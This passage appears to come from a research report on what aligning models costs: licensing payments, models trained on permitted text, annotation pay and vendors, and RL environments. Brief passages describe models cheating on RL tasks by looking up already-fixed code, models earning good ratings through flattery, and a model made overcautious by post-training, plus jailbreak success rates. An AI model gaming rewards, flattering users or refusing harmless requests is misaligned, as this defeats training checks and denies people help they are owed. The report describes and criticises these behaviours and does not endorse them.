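This can drive away sellers of good archives. Suppose half the archives on offer are worth $10 million to a developer and half are worth $2 million, and the developer can't tell them apart. It will pay at most the average, $6 million. Owners of good archives who want at least $8 million will refuse, so anyone who accepts probably has a poor archive. Once the developer realises this, it lowers its offer to $2 million. Economists call this adverse selection, and the standard example is the market for used cars.

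Jia and colleagues propose a way for a developer to estimate an archive's value without seeing all of it. The owner would reveal only a sample, and the developer would train small models on it and use the results to predict how much the whole archive would improve a large model. The idea is sensible, but they have not built such a system, and they say it is unclear how well predictions from these tests carry over to other kinds of model and more complex tasks.

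Buyers also can't tell from inspecting the data whether the seller has the right to sell it. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% lacked licence information. Meta had a similar problem with book publishers.

Two buyers who know exactly what is in an archive may still value it very differently. A medical journal is worth a lot to a developer with no medical text and much less to one that already has fifty similar journals. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, reports the argument that a model needs only one enchilada recipe, so even the owner of the world's best one has little bargaining power. Free text from Common Crawl also limits what owners can charge for ordinary text.

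Pending court rulings give developers another reason to wait. Pachal points out that few want to set up a system for paying for training data if a judge may soon decide that they can have it for free. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) describes sellers as "negotiating blind", because they rarely know how often an AI company uses their text or how much the company earns from it.

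### The move to live answers

Kelly has logged 99 licensing deals. The vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, but by his count, training was the emphasis in only about 40–50% of deals by September 2026. More of the money now goes to the use of articles in live answers.

The legal position partly explains this. According to Pachal, the US Department of Justice told the court in the *New York Times* case that training on publishers' text is fair use, but conceded that an answer that reproduces an original work may not be. Publishers also have more bargaining power over new text, because developers already have copies of most old articles.

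However, publishers have not become rich by selling live use of their articles. Pachal cites an estimate that companies scraping the web and reselling the results already take in about $1 billion a year, very little of which reaches the newsrooms that wrote the articles.

Anthropic's agreement with AP is the clearest recent example of a payment for live use. The company had long relied on fair use and had never paid a digital news publisher for content. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026), citing *Adweek*, reports that Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave users live data credited to AP on 3 November 2026, the night of the US midterm elections, under a deal signed shortly before. Neither company has disclosed the deal's price or length, and *Adweek* did not say that the deal included AP's archive. OpenAI had already licensed AP's election data through the 2028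 elections, according to Variety's *Associated Press, OpenAI Strike Deal for Election Data* (2026).

Later that month, news emerged that Meta had signed a multi-year deal with the magazine publisher Condé Nast, again at an undisclosed price. Davies links the deal to the spread of Muse, Meta's AI assistant, to new countries where users ask about local news, sport and politics. Meta had signed seven similar deals a year earlier. An executive at People Inc., one of those seven publishers, described its contract as an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal", so the price does not rise if Meta uses the articles more.

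### Selling as a group

Smaller publishers rarely get such offers, and some now sell licences together. The Internet Licensing Collective, a nonprofit formerly called RSL, offers a blanket licence that covers all its members' content for one fee. Yahoo became its first customer in November 2026, for an AI search engine called Scout. The fee depends on the customer's revenue, which makes it easier for new companies to afford, but the collective's co-founder would not reveal what Yahoo pays (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*).

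The collective then divides the money by use. A publisher earns less if Scout only checks a fact against its article and more if Scout displays the content and names the source, according to an excerpt from Guaglione's article in Deck (2026).

On the day of the Yahoo announcement, the consultancy Mather Economics estimated that collective licences could bring publishers 15–35% of AI companies' revenue. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that would be $1.5–3.5 billion a year, at least thirty times what News Corp gets from OpenAI. The estimate comes from an economic model and no public deal comes close to it, so it seems more useful as an opening bid than as a forecast.

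Publishers can also cooperate without selling licences jointly. The BBC, the *Guardian*, the *Financial Times*, the *Telegraph* and Sky News launched the SPUR coalition in February 2026 to agree on common standards for licences. More than 40 new members had joined by October, including the *New York Times* and the *Economist*, as Tobitt reports in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (2026). The coalition does not sell licences, and its members can still make their own deals.

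Negotiating together doesn't guarantee publishers a licensing deal. Almost all of Denmark's news industry negotiates through a single organisation, but OpenAI has not signed a deal with it, and in February 2026 the organisation announced a lawsuit against OpenAI. The Reuters Institute quotes the organisation's chief executive as saying that OpenAI does not dispute having trained on Danish articles but refuses to pay for them.

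Governments could set the price themselves through a statutory licence, which lets anyone use the text without asking permission. The Brookings commentary favours a version that lets publishers opt out and make their own deals. Because every developer would pay the same rate, a statutory licence would add little to the alignment tax.

### Which payments buy training data, and does anyone pay for safety?

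HarperCollins's contract is clearly for training. Google's contract with Reddit covers training and search, and Amazon's contract with the *New York Times* covers training and the display of summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa. In both cases, the share of the fee that pays for training is unknown. Anthropic's deal with AP and Yahoo's deal with the collective appear to cover only live answers. Meta's deals are harder to classify. Davies writes that the earlier seven were meant to incorporate publishers' content into Meta's language model, which could mean training, retrieval or both.

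None of these buyers has publicly given safety as its reason. Microsoft is building a marketplace where AI companies can buy publishers' content, which it says "improves their products" (TechBriefly, 2026). Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the *New York Times* described its deal with Amazon as a way to bring its journalism to Amazon's customers. A publishing consultant told Davies that Condé Nast's product and lifestyle articles could support Meta's shopping features. Some buyers may also be paying to end lawsuits. OpenAI settled with the Brazilian newspaper *Folha* by signing a commercial agreement, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026).

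The closest thing to a safety reason is in Anthropic's October 2026 announcement that it would add voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works to Claude. The aims included preventing misuse, according to NewsRadio 630 WLAP's *Anthropic To Add Voter Data To Claude AI Before Midterms* (2026). But this information was for live answers, and accurate election information also improves the product. The Brookings commentary argues that journalism contributes to the safety of language models, but its author speaks for publishers, not for a company that buys their text.

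The public evidence suggests that a developer that dropped its safety goals would still pay nearly all of these fees, so under the incremental rule they add almost nothing to the alignment tax. Companies don't always explain their purchases, so safety may have been an undisclosed part of their reasoning. A developer that wanted licensed books only to make a model more careful could probably afford them. At HarperCollins's price, 1,000 medical and legal titles would cost $5 million.

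## How well do models do on open and licensed text alone?

A developer that will neither buy licences nor take text without permission has to train on whatever is left. This saves money but may produce a less capable model. The loss of ability depends on how strictly the developer defines permission. Leaving out websites that object to AI crawlers seems to reduce ability very little. Using only text that its owners have released for free reuse reduces it more, mainly because there is much less of that text.

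### Leaving out websites that object

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained otherwise identical 1.5-billion-parameter models on two versions of FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb. One version was complete, and the other left out every site whose robots.txt file blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, even if the site had allowed crawling when Common Crawl copied it. This removed 8% of the tokens, with news, science and health sites losing the most.

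After 100 billion tokens, the model trained on the complete corpus averaged 42.5% on ten general tests, and the model trained on the filtered corpus averaged 42.8%. Without one test that has two answer options, the filtered model is about 0.3 points behind. The difference is negligible either way. The team then also removed text from 1,158 news publishers, another 4% of the text, and the average was still 42.6%.

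Models this small are a weak test, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. All three scored about 32% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam where guessing gets 25%, so their scores had little room to fall.

Copies of some of the removed text also stayed in the corpus because other sites had republished it. In the complete corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words or word pieces with a *New York Times* article. Filtering reduced this only to 0.267%, mostly because of these copies. The copies help the model, but they also mean that opting out does not fully remove the *Times*'s text.

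The losses were in specialised knowledge. The filtered model did worse on facts that usually appear in tables and lists, and on claims altered to mislead it. It also did worse on medicine. The team took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of filtered text and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without objecting medical sites such as WebMD and Healthline. Including them raised its score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research, from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a mixed test of health and science from 44.5 to 46.9. In a shorter version of the experiment, the PubMedQA score did not improve. The medical loss is small, but it matters for alignment because a model with less knowledge of drug interactions will give a worse answer about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, however cautious it is. A developer could fill the medical gap by licensing medical books.

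All of this treats sites that have not opted out as having consented. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, considered two rules for filtering MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images. Excluding sites known to have opted out removes about 2% of the collection, while keeping only sites in their database of robots.txt files would remove about 96%.

### Apertus

Apertus, a family of Swiss models from ETH Zürich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, applies the opt-out rule on a much larger scale. The first version, released in September 2025, has 8 or 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the opt-out filter removed more English text than text in other languages. Version 1.5 followed in October 2026, after further training on text, images and audio. Much of the text is ordinary web text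 still under copyright, so the models are evidence about training without sites that opted out, not about training on openly licensed text alone.

Xu and colleagues compared the smaller model, before post-training, with others of similar size. These are its average scores in percent:

| Model | General language | Factual knowledge | Reasoning, mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 66.6 | 43.5 | 53.1 |
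| OLMo 3 7B | 61.9 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| Marin 8B | 67.1 | 42.9 | 43.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6 | 42.1 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 69.6 | 60.1 | 71.9 |

Apertus is about as good as Meta's older Llama 3.1 and much worse than Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus averages 47.3 on factual knowledge, while a Qwen3.5 model with only 27 billion parameters averages 67.7. Opt-outs probably explain little of this difference, because OLMo 3 and Marin, whose developers also publish their training data, are about as far behind Qwen3.5 on knowledge. The Fan experiment isolates the effect of respecting opt-outs, but the table can't, because its models also differ in compute, methods and much else.

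### Openly licensed text only

A stricter developer would use only text in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources for *The Common Pile v0.1*. It includes research papers, patents, court opinions, open-source code, Wikipedia, books published before 1929 and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. They left out text written by language models because it is unclear whether anyone can put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed text.

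Licence labels are often wrong. People repost copyrighted work under open licences that they had no right to grant, which the team calls "license laundering". A Creative Commons notice on a web page may also cover only one of the page's pictures. The team therefore checked the 1,000 largest web domains by hand and kept only those where the licence covered everything.

To compare the Common Pile with other corpora, the team trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each. On every test, the Common Pile model beat the models trained on three earlier open corpora. One of those corpora was *Common Corpus* (2025), a collection with French government support that is about as large as the Common Pile but has much less English.

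The model trained on FineWeb, which is scraped from the web, still did best on most tests. The Common Pile model won on MMLU and ARC, which consist of exam questions, but did significantly worse on three tests of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the corpus lacks relevant text, and cite work linking one of these tests to personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports. This makes sense, because scientists and governments often publish under open licences, while someone blogging about fixing a bicycle rarely thinks to add one.

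The team then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The first was trained on 1 trillion tokens and beat models of the same size and training length, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It was especially good at programming. The second was trained on 2 trillion tokens and was competitive with Llama 2.

These comparisons measure the quality of open text fairly, but they understate the disadvantage of relying on it. They hold the number of tokens fixed, when the main advantage of scraping is that it provides more tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B on 36 trillion tokens, and it beat both Comma models on most tests. Training the second Comma model on 2 trillion tokens required repeating some sources up to 16 times. For a developer who wants to compete with current models, the shortage of open text is probably a bigger problem than its quality.

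Later work has produced better small models but hasn't shown that open text is enough for a large one. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained only on Common Pile text. It did better than other openly trained models of its size, but worse than both Comma and models that carry a copyright risk. *MixtureVitae* (2025) adds model-written text to fill gaps in reasoning and dialogue, and its models beat those trained on other permissively licensed corpora at sizes up to 1.7 billion parameters.

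### What copyrighted books and newspapers add

To help decide whether to compensate authors, Norway's government asked the National Library to measure what their work contributes to language models. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, trained 7-billion-parameter models with and without books and newspapers that publishers control. The rights holders agreed to the experiment. The corpus without this material had 40 billion words and the full one had 82 billion, but both models trained for the same number of steps.

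The full corpus raised scores on 28 Norwegian tasks by an average of 6.7%. To see which texts helped, the team took the model trained without copyrighted material and trained it further on one type at a time:

| Added text | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | +6.4% |
| Non-fiction books | +3.2% |
| Fiction | −1.4% |

Some of the gains may come from the extra training, which the comparison model did not get. The result for fiction is also less negative than it looks, because the model's text became more varied after training on novels, and the tests did not cover creative writing, where novels would be most likely to help.

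Including newspapers in the training data helped in Norwegian, but removing them made no difference in English, most likely because English has plenty of substitutes, including republished articles, while Norwegian has few. Copyrighted text made very little difference when de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English, instead of training from scratch. But a developer who wants to use only permitted text can't rely on this approach, because Mistral's training data is undisclosed and may include similar copyrighted material.

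The experiment also showed that permission to use text can be fragile. After seeing the results, some rights holders demanded that their agreements be reinterpreted, and the team could not release the models as planned. The team removed about a billion words of newspaper text and trained replacement models, which performed about as well.

### Making a small corpus go further

A developer can have the model read the same text several times. Each pass teaches it less, because it has already learned part of what the text contains. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). If a corpus has U different tokens and the model reads it k times, the result is worth about as much as a single reading of

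U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−(k − 1)/15.4))]

new tokens. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original corpus. Six passes, the most that Kandpal and colleagues aimed for in their first model, are worth 5.3 times the corpus. Sixteen are worth only 10.6 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times.

This limit matters most outside English. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schröder et al., 2025) presents the largest collection of openly licensed German text, with about 155 billion tokens. By the formula, even endless repetition would make it equivalent to at most 2.5 trillion new tokens, about 7% of the number used to train Qwen3.

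Better selection also helps, because repeating a good page can improve a model more than adding a bad one. The Common Pile's second-largest source is patents, which are repetitive and oddly worded. The team therefore trained a small test model on each large source and gave more weight to the sources that produced better models. The last phase of Comma's training used only the best sources. Apertus uses only the top-rated 10% of its multilingual web documents.

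However, stricter selection means more repetition. If a developer keeps only the best tenth of a corpus, the model has to read it ten times to train on the same number of tokens, and by the formula ten readings are worth only 7.8 times as much as one. Selection also can't supply missing material, such as bicycle tutorials if nobody has released any.

### Does permitted text make a model behave better?

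A licence determines who may use a text, but not whether a model should imitate it. The old books in the Common Pile are lawful to use, but they contain the medicine and racial attitudes of their time. A copyrighted nursing textbook could be a much better example. Kandpal and colleagues filtered out toxic text, but a developer can run the same filter on scraped text. Their main evaluation of Comma tests knowledge, reasoning and programming, but not safety.

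Fan and colleagues found one improvement in behaviour. The model trained without data from objecting sites reproduced slightly less of the original wording when given the opening of a *New York Times* article. This is good for the newspaper but has little to do with whether the model lies or helps criminals. The Norwegian tests did include bias and truthfulness, but the paper's results for the models that started from Mistral are inconsistent. The model trained with copyrighted material did best according to the text, but in the table it ranks below the one trained without it.

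Apertus has the most detailed safety results. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time against the smaller Apertus 1.5, compared with 21.0% for OLMo 3 7B and 1.6% for Qwen3.5 9B. The rate was 29.1% for the larger Apertus model, lower than the 39.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. The smaller model refused nearly all harmful requests that were put plainly but often complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. Xu and colleagues say that limited ability, rather than alignment, is the main protection against misuse of Apertus.

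Post-training had a much clearer effect on the same model. Of the requests that mostly just look harmful, the smaller Apertus refused 3.6% after the first stage of post-training and 81.5% after the last, with the same pretraining text. Some of those requests deserve a refusal, but a rate that high suggests the model became too cautious.

*Multi-SFT* (2026) comes closest to testing safety with the licence held constant. It describes training EuroLLM 9B, a European model, on permissively licensed instructions and answers. The model scored 36.3 on M-ALERT, a multilingual safety test, when trained on the English originals, and 56.3 when trained on multilingual versions of the same datasets. The sources and licences were the same, so neither explains the 20-point gain, which most likely came from the languages of the examples.

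## What does human annotation cost, and who buys and sells it?

Post-training, the stage that made Apertus so much more cautious, usually relies heavily on annotation. Annotators earn from about $10 to several hundred dollars an hour, and at least one large vendor charges developers about 50% more than it pays its workers. Total spending is probably several billion dollars a year. Most of that seems to go toward making models better at professional work, so only part of it can count as alignment tax.

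### From image labels to rubrics

Annotation used to be cheap and simple. In the early 2010s, thousands of people labelled pictures of cats and dogs for pennies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Scale AI later built a platform where workers drew boxes around stop signs and traffic cones for makers of self-driving cars. After ChatGPT launched, developers needed people to rate chatbots' answers, and some raters needed qualifications, such as medical training to judge medical advice. *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025) describes how Surge AI, a vendor that paid workers more and checked quality more strictly, overtook Scale in revenue during this period.

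Ratings are a crude signal, though, because a model can get good ones by flattering users, which is easier to learn than checking facts. Programming offers a better signal because a computer can run the code to test whether it works. The model can then try a problem many times and learn from the attempts that succeed. In early 2024, Scale asked Mercor, then a small recruitment company, for 1,200 software engineers to produce training data for coding. Mercor soon began selling directly to AI developers.

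Developers can't test a legal brief by running it, as they can with code, so they pay lawyers, consultants and other professionals to write rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer to a given question contains. For a question about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, a rubric might give 5 points for warning about serious bleeding, 3 for telling the user to ask a pharmacist or doctor first, and 2 for mentioning paracetamol as a possible alternative. An answer with the warning and the referral but no alternative would score 8 out of 10. A preference rating would show only that a rater preferred this answer to another one.

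Real rubrics are longer. One that OpenAI published, about an unresponsive neighbour, has 19 criteria, including checking for a pulse and performing CPR. It is part of a medical test with nearly 50,000 criteria in total. Annotators told Dzieza and Field they often spend ten hours or more refining a single rubric, and people in the industry said developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run. Developers still buy the older kinds of data, according to Surge's founder, Edwin Chen.

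### One task from order to delivery

Developers often order data to fix a weakness in a model. If the model is bad at chemistry, for example, the developer asks a vendor for material written by chemists. The vendor estimates the cost and recruits the workers. Zhou (2026), in *揭秘Mercor* ("Mercor unmasked"), describes a Mercor advert for specialists in Chinese law. Applicants needed an advanced law degree and at least two years of practice in China. They also had to pass two interviews conducted by an AI and a paid trial.

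On some Mercor projects, each worker is either a writer or a reviewer. The writer composes a prompt, perhaps with a file attached, such as a contract to analyse. Developers sometimes want only prompts that their model can't handle, so the writer tries the prompt on the model and starts again if the answer is good. The writer then produces the rubric and sometimes an ideal answer, which the industry calls a golden output. Some workers also have to write out every step of their reasoning in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, according to Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026).

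The writer submits the task, and the reviewer approves it or sends it back for changes. Some tasks end up marked "discarded", but they still cost money if the writer is paid by the hour. If reviewers discarded one task in four, each accepted task would cost a third more.

The vendor delivers the approved tasks in batches and pauses the project while the developer checks whether they improve the model. The developer may then ask only for organic chemists, or decide that it has enough chemistry and needs biology. During training, the model answers each prompt, and an expert or a second model grades the answer against the rubric. Mercor told *Time* that AI grading agreed with human reviewers 89% of the time on APEX, Mercor's own set of professional tests.

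### What workers earn

Pay depends mostly on the worker's profession. Kandpal and Raffel's range for annotation began at about $1 an hour, but recent adverts for American professionals offer far more. In the table below, the January 2026 figures come from Fortune (2026) and the October figures from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The others come from Zhou and from Dzieza's two articles.

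| Work | Date | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Bilingual work, Mercor | January 2026 | From $10 |
| Tagging Instagram videos, Mercor | November 2025 | $21, then $16 |
| Chatbot training, Surge | December 2025 | About $30 |
| Chinese law, Mercor | Reported September 2026 | $70–80 |
| Average across Mercor | January 2026 | $86 |
| Software engineering | October 2026 | Up to $120 |
| Finance, Mercor | January 2026 | Up to $150 |
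| Condensed matter physics | October 2026 | $170 |
| Civil rights law | October 2026 | Up to $400 |

Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that a few workers make even more. Most of these rates are American, since 80% of the contractors Mercor hired in 2025 were in the United States. The lawyers qualified in China get about a fifth of the top rate for American lawyers, though they mainly translate, adapt and check legal material, which may be easier work.

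High hourly rates don't mean high incomes for most workers. In May 2026, Mercor was paying its contractors over $14 million a week, and over 30,000 of them were active each week. That is roughly $470 each, or five to six hours of work at the average rate of $86. Some earn much more, such as a playwright Dzieza spoke to who was making $10,000 a month. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), puts the company's network at more than five million experts, so fewer than 1% have paid work in a typical week.

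### What developers pay

Developers pay the vendor, which pays the workers. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. About two thirds of the revenue went to contractors, so customers paid about $1.50 for every dollar a contractor received. If the same ratio held on every project, an hour at the average rate of $86 would cost the developer $129, and an hour with the $400 lawyer would cost $600.

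At that price, a rubric that takes ten hours to write costs $1,290 before anyone reviews it, and ten thousand would cost about $13 million. The cost rises as models improve, because it takes longer to find questions they can't answer. Dzieza describes a linguist who used to submit three or four rubrics a week and by late 2025 was lucky to manage one. If the linguist's weekly hours and pay had stayed the same, each rubric would have cost three or four times as much.

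The third that Mercor keeps is roughly its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic"; Qiezi, 2026) reports that this margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and that Mercor expects it to reach 56% by 2030. At that margin, contractors would get at most 44% of the revenue, and customers would pay about $2.27 for each dollar contractors receive. Mercor made this forecast to attract investors, so it is probably optimistic. Developers who object to the markup can hire annotators themselves. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain, who studied the market for the research organisation Epoch AI, that developers were already doing substantially more of this work in-house.

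The $614 million is gross revenue, which includes the money that Mercor passes on to contractors. Net revenue would be only about $205 million. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, warns that Mercor's headline numbers are gross, which matters to investors who want to know how much the company keeps. Gross revenue is the right measure for the alignment tax because the developer pays all of it. But adding up several vendors' gross revenues can count the same money twice. When Scale recruited engineers through Mercor, some of what developers paid Scale probably became Mercor's revenue too.

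Vendors also often quote annualised revenue, which is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, this is much higher than what it has actually earned. Mercor announced annualised revenue of $500 million in September 2025, but it earned about $360 million in all of 2025, based on the $614 million being 70% more than that year's revenue.

### How large is the market?

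Nobody publishes good statistics on what developers spend on training data. Investors and industry insiders gave Dzieza and Field rough estimates of over $10 billion for 2025, with about five companies spending the vast majority of it. Vendors' revenues are easier to find, though most figures come from press reports and unnamed sources. The figure for Handshake, which began as a job site for students and now recruits experts, comes from The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. The figures for Surge, Scale and Micro1, another former recruitment company, come from Dzieza and Field.

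| Vendor | Period | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Surge | 2024 | Over $1 billion |
| Scale | 2024 | $870 million |
| Scale | 2025, expected | About $2 billion |
| Micro1 | Mid-2025, annualised | $100 million |
| Mercor | 2025 | About $360 million |
| Mercor | June 2026, annualised | $2 billion |
| Handshake | January 2026, annualised | $550 million |
| Handshake | Later in 2026, annualised | Nearly $1 billion |

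The vendors' 2025 revenues fall well short of the $10 billion estimate. Scale and Mercor together earned less than $2.4 billion, and part of Scale's revenue came from software and government contracts. Even if Surge doubled its 2024 revenue, the three would have earned about $4.4 billion. Smaller vendors and developers' own annotation teams could account for some of the difference, but the estimate may also be too high. The market has grown quickly since then, and by mid-2026 Mercor and Handshake alone were earning at a rate of almost $3 billion a year.

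Chinese vendors seem to be much smaller. One that resembles Surge had only $30 million in orders when investors valued it at $1 billion, according to The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*. That valuation was 33 times its orders, while Mercor's $20 billion valuation in November 2026 was about ten times its annualised revenue in June. Investors evidently expect Chinese demand to grow.

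Relying on so few customers is risky for vendors. Appen, an Australian vendor, got 80% of its revenue from five technology companies. Its market value fell from $4.3 billion in August 2020 to less than $130 million by the end of 2025. When Meta bought its stake in Scale, rival developers moved their orders to other vendors, and demand for Handshake's services tripled overnight. Mercor lost Meta's business after a data breach in spring 2026, and by late July Meta had not returned. A breach at a vendor is serious for a developer because the tasks it orders reveal where its model is weak and what it plans to improve.

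Vendors report that software engineering is the largest field in developers' orders, followed by finance and consulting. Customers pay for these skills, so a developer with no interest in safety would want them just as much. Under the incremental rule, spending on them adds nothing to the alignment tax.

### What RL environments cost

A model learning to use software needs practice as well as a rubric. It can practice in an RL environment, which is a simulated workplace such as a copy of Airbnb's website where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates. A program checks the answer. Around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at AI developers and companies that build environments. Several put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, but a few complex programming tasks cost as much as $20,000.

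The simulated software costs extra. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack, a workplace messaging service, can cost $300,000. One copy may support hundreds of tasks. If a developer bought the Slack copy along with 300 tasks at $1,000 each, the package would cost $600,000, or $2,000 a task. Sellers charge four to five times as much if they agree not to sell the package to anyone else, which would raise the total to between $2.4 million and $3 million.

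These tasks are expensive partly because they take a lot of manual work. Mercor made a set of programming tests with the coding company Cognition. For a single fault-finding task, engineers wrote 500 to 1,000 lines of normal activity logs, then mixed in 10 to 20 lines with symptoms of the fault. They also had to set up chat records, monitoring software and a reference solution.

The difficulty has to be right too. In a common training method, the model attempts each task many times, and the algorithm reinforces what the successful attempts did differently. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, the model learns nothing. Several buyers and sellers therefore wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time. If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is

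1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴

This is about 73% when p is 2% but only 6% when p is 0.1%, so most of the computing used on a task that hard would be wasted. Tasks also have a limited useful life, because the developer may drop one and buy a harder one once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

Finally, the seller has to prevent cheating. A model that is supposed to fix a bug may instead look up a later version of the program, in which a human has already fixed it, and get full marks without learning to fix bugs. Finding and closing such loopholes takes many rounds of testing. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently called resistance to cheating the most important sign of quality.

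Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year starting September 2025. That is a lot for training data, but far less than leading developers spend on computing.

### Are expensive tasks worth the money?

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that developers should pay more for each task. They start with the cost of the computing that a task uses over its life:

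- 500,000 tokens per attempt × 64 attempts = 32 million tokens
- 32 million tokens × $15 per million = $480 per training run
- $480 × 5 training runs = $2,400

The $15 was the price customers paid at the time for text from Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the 64 attempts match the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The 500,000 tokens per attempt were a forecast for 2026. In August 2025, attempts averaged about 100,000 tokens, which would lower the lifetime cost to $480.

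A developer who spends $2,400 on computing for a task gains little by choosing one that is a few hundred dollars cheaper but teaches the model less. Erdil and colleagues therefore expected the price of a task to rise with the cost of computing, to a few thousand dollars within about a year.

Whether a more expensive task is worth its price depends on how much more it teaches the model and how much computing costs per task. Suppose a $1,000 task teaches as much as two $100 tasks. If computing costs $2,400 per task, the expensive task costs $3,400 in total and the two cheap ones cost $5,000. If computing costs $480 per task, the totals are $1,480 and $1,160. Cheap tasks can be the better buy even at $2,400 of computing per task if each teaches 80% as much as the $1,000 task, because the same amount of learning then costs $3,125 with cheap tasks and $3,400 with expensive ones.

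Erdil and colleagues don't measure how much more a model learns from an expensive task. They also work for Mechanize, a start-up that builds and sells such tasks. They value computing at the price customers pay, which is right only if the developer could otherwise have sold it. A few months after their prediction, the usual price range in Barber and Denain's interviews was still $200 to $2,000. But their argument helps explain why developers pay that much when a program could generate simpler tasks for almost nothing.

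### What working conditions do to the data

Because developers keep changing their orders, annotators' work stops and starts. Dzieza describes Katya, a writer who was enjoying a Mercor project when the company paused it two days after she joined, then cancelled it. On a later project, Katya had to write rubrics and also find prompts that the model couldn't answer, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. Nearly all of the more than 30 workers Dzieza interviewed reported falling pay, tighter time limits and growing demands as projects continued.

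The way vendors sell their work partly explains this. A vendor estimates the cost before it knows how long the tasks will take. If the developer then changes the instructions and each task takes longer, the vendor earns less unless it cuts pay or makes people work faster.

About 5,000 workers tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour on a Mercor project for Meta. Mercor ended the project in November 2025 and invited workers to do the same job for $16 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. A Mercor spokesperson called press reports about this inaccurate, and Foody said the company had told workers the first project was temporary.

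Mercor can pay less than the minimum wage only if its workers are independent contractors, who also have no right to overtime pay, paid leave or health insurance. Workers filed three class-action lawsuits against the company in the six months to March 2026, arguing that it controls them so closely that they are really employees. Surge and Scale have faced similar suits, and Scale was settling. If the workers won and labour costs rose by 20%, a vendor like Mercor would have to charge developers about 13% more, because pay makes up two thirds of the price.

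Mercor records working hours with a program called Insightful, which can take screenshots and flag time as unproductive. Mercor's published policy requires a person to check the screenshots and the circumstances before deducting any hours. But workers who feared losing their place for being slow told Dzieza that they switched the program off and kept working unpaid. This makes tasks look quicker than they are, which may lead Mercor to set even tighter time limits for the next batch.

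The same pressure tempts workers to use chatbots, which the vendors forbid. One retail expert's time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. The expert turned off Insightful and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to help write prompts that those chatbots couldn't answer, then used another chatbot to make the result sound more human. Higher pay alone might not have prevented this, since the main problem was the time limit.

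Secret chatbot use by raters is especially bad for safety data. The developer pays for human judgement because a model may have blind spots, and a rater who asks a similar model for the answer will probably miss the same errors. Employees of data companies told Dzieza that screening out AI-written text is a constant battle, and a researcher at a newer AI company raised the same problem with Barber and Denain. These accounts show that the problem is real, but not what share of the work chatbots secretly do.

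## Do better human examples and ratings make models better aligned?

Better human examples and ratings make models more helpful, and fairly small amounts of safety data make them refuse more harmful requests. The evidence on honesty is weaker, because raters can reward only what they can check. Very little evidence shows how models behave when nobody is monitoring them. Training on a few thousand wrong answers about one subject can also make a model behave badly on many others.

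### The early results, 2022–2023

The first large test was OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. They wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked model answers to 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels.

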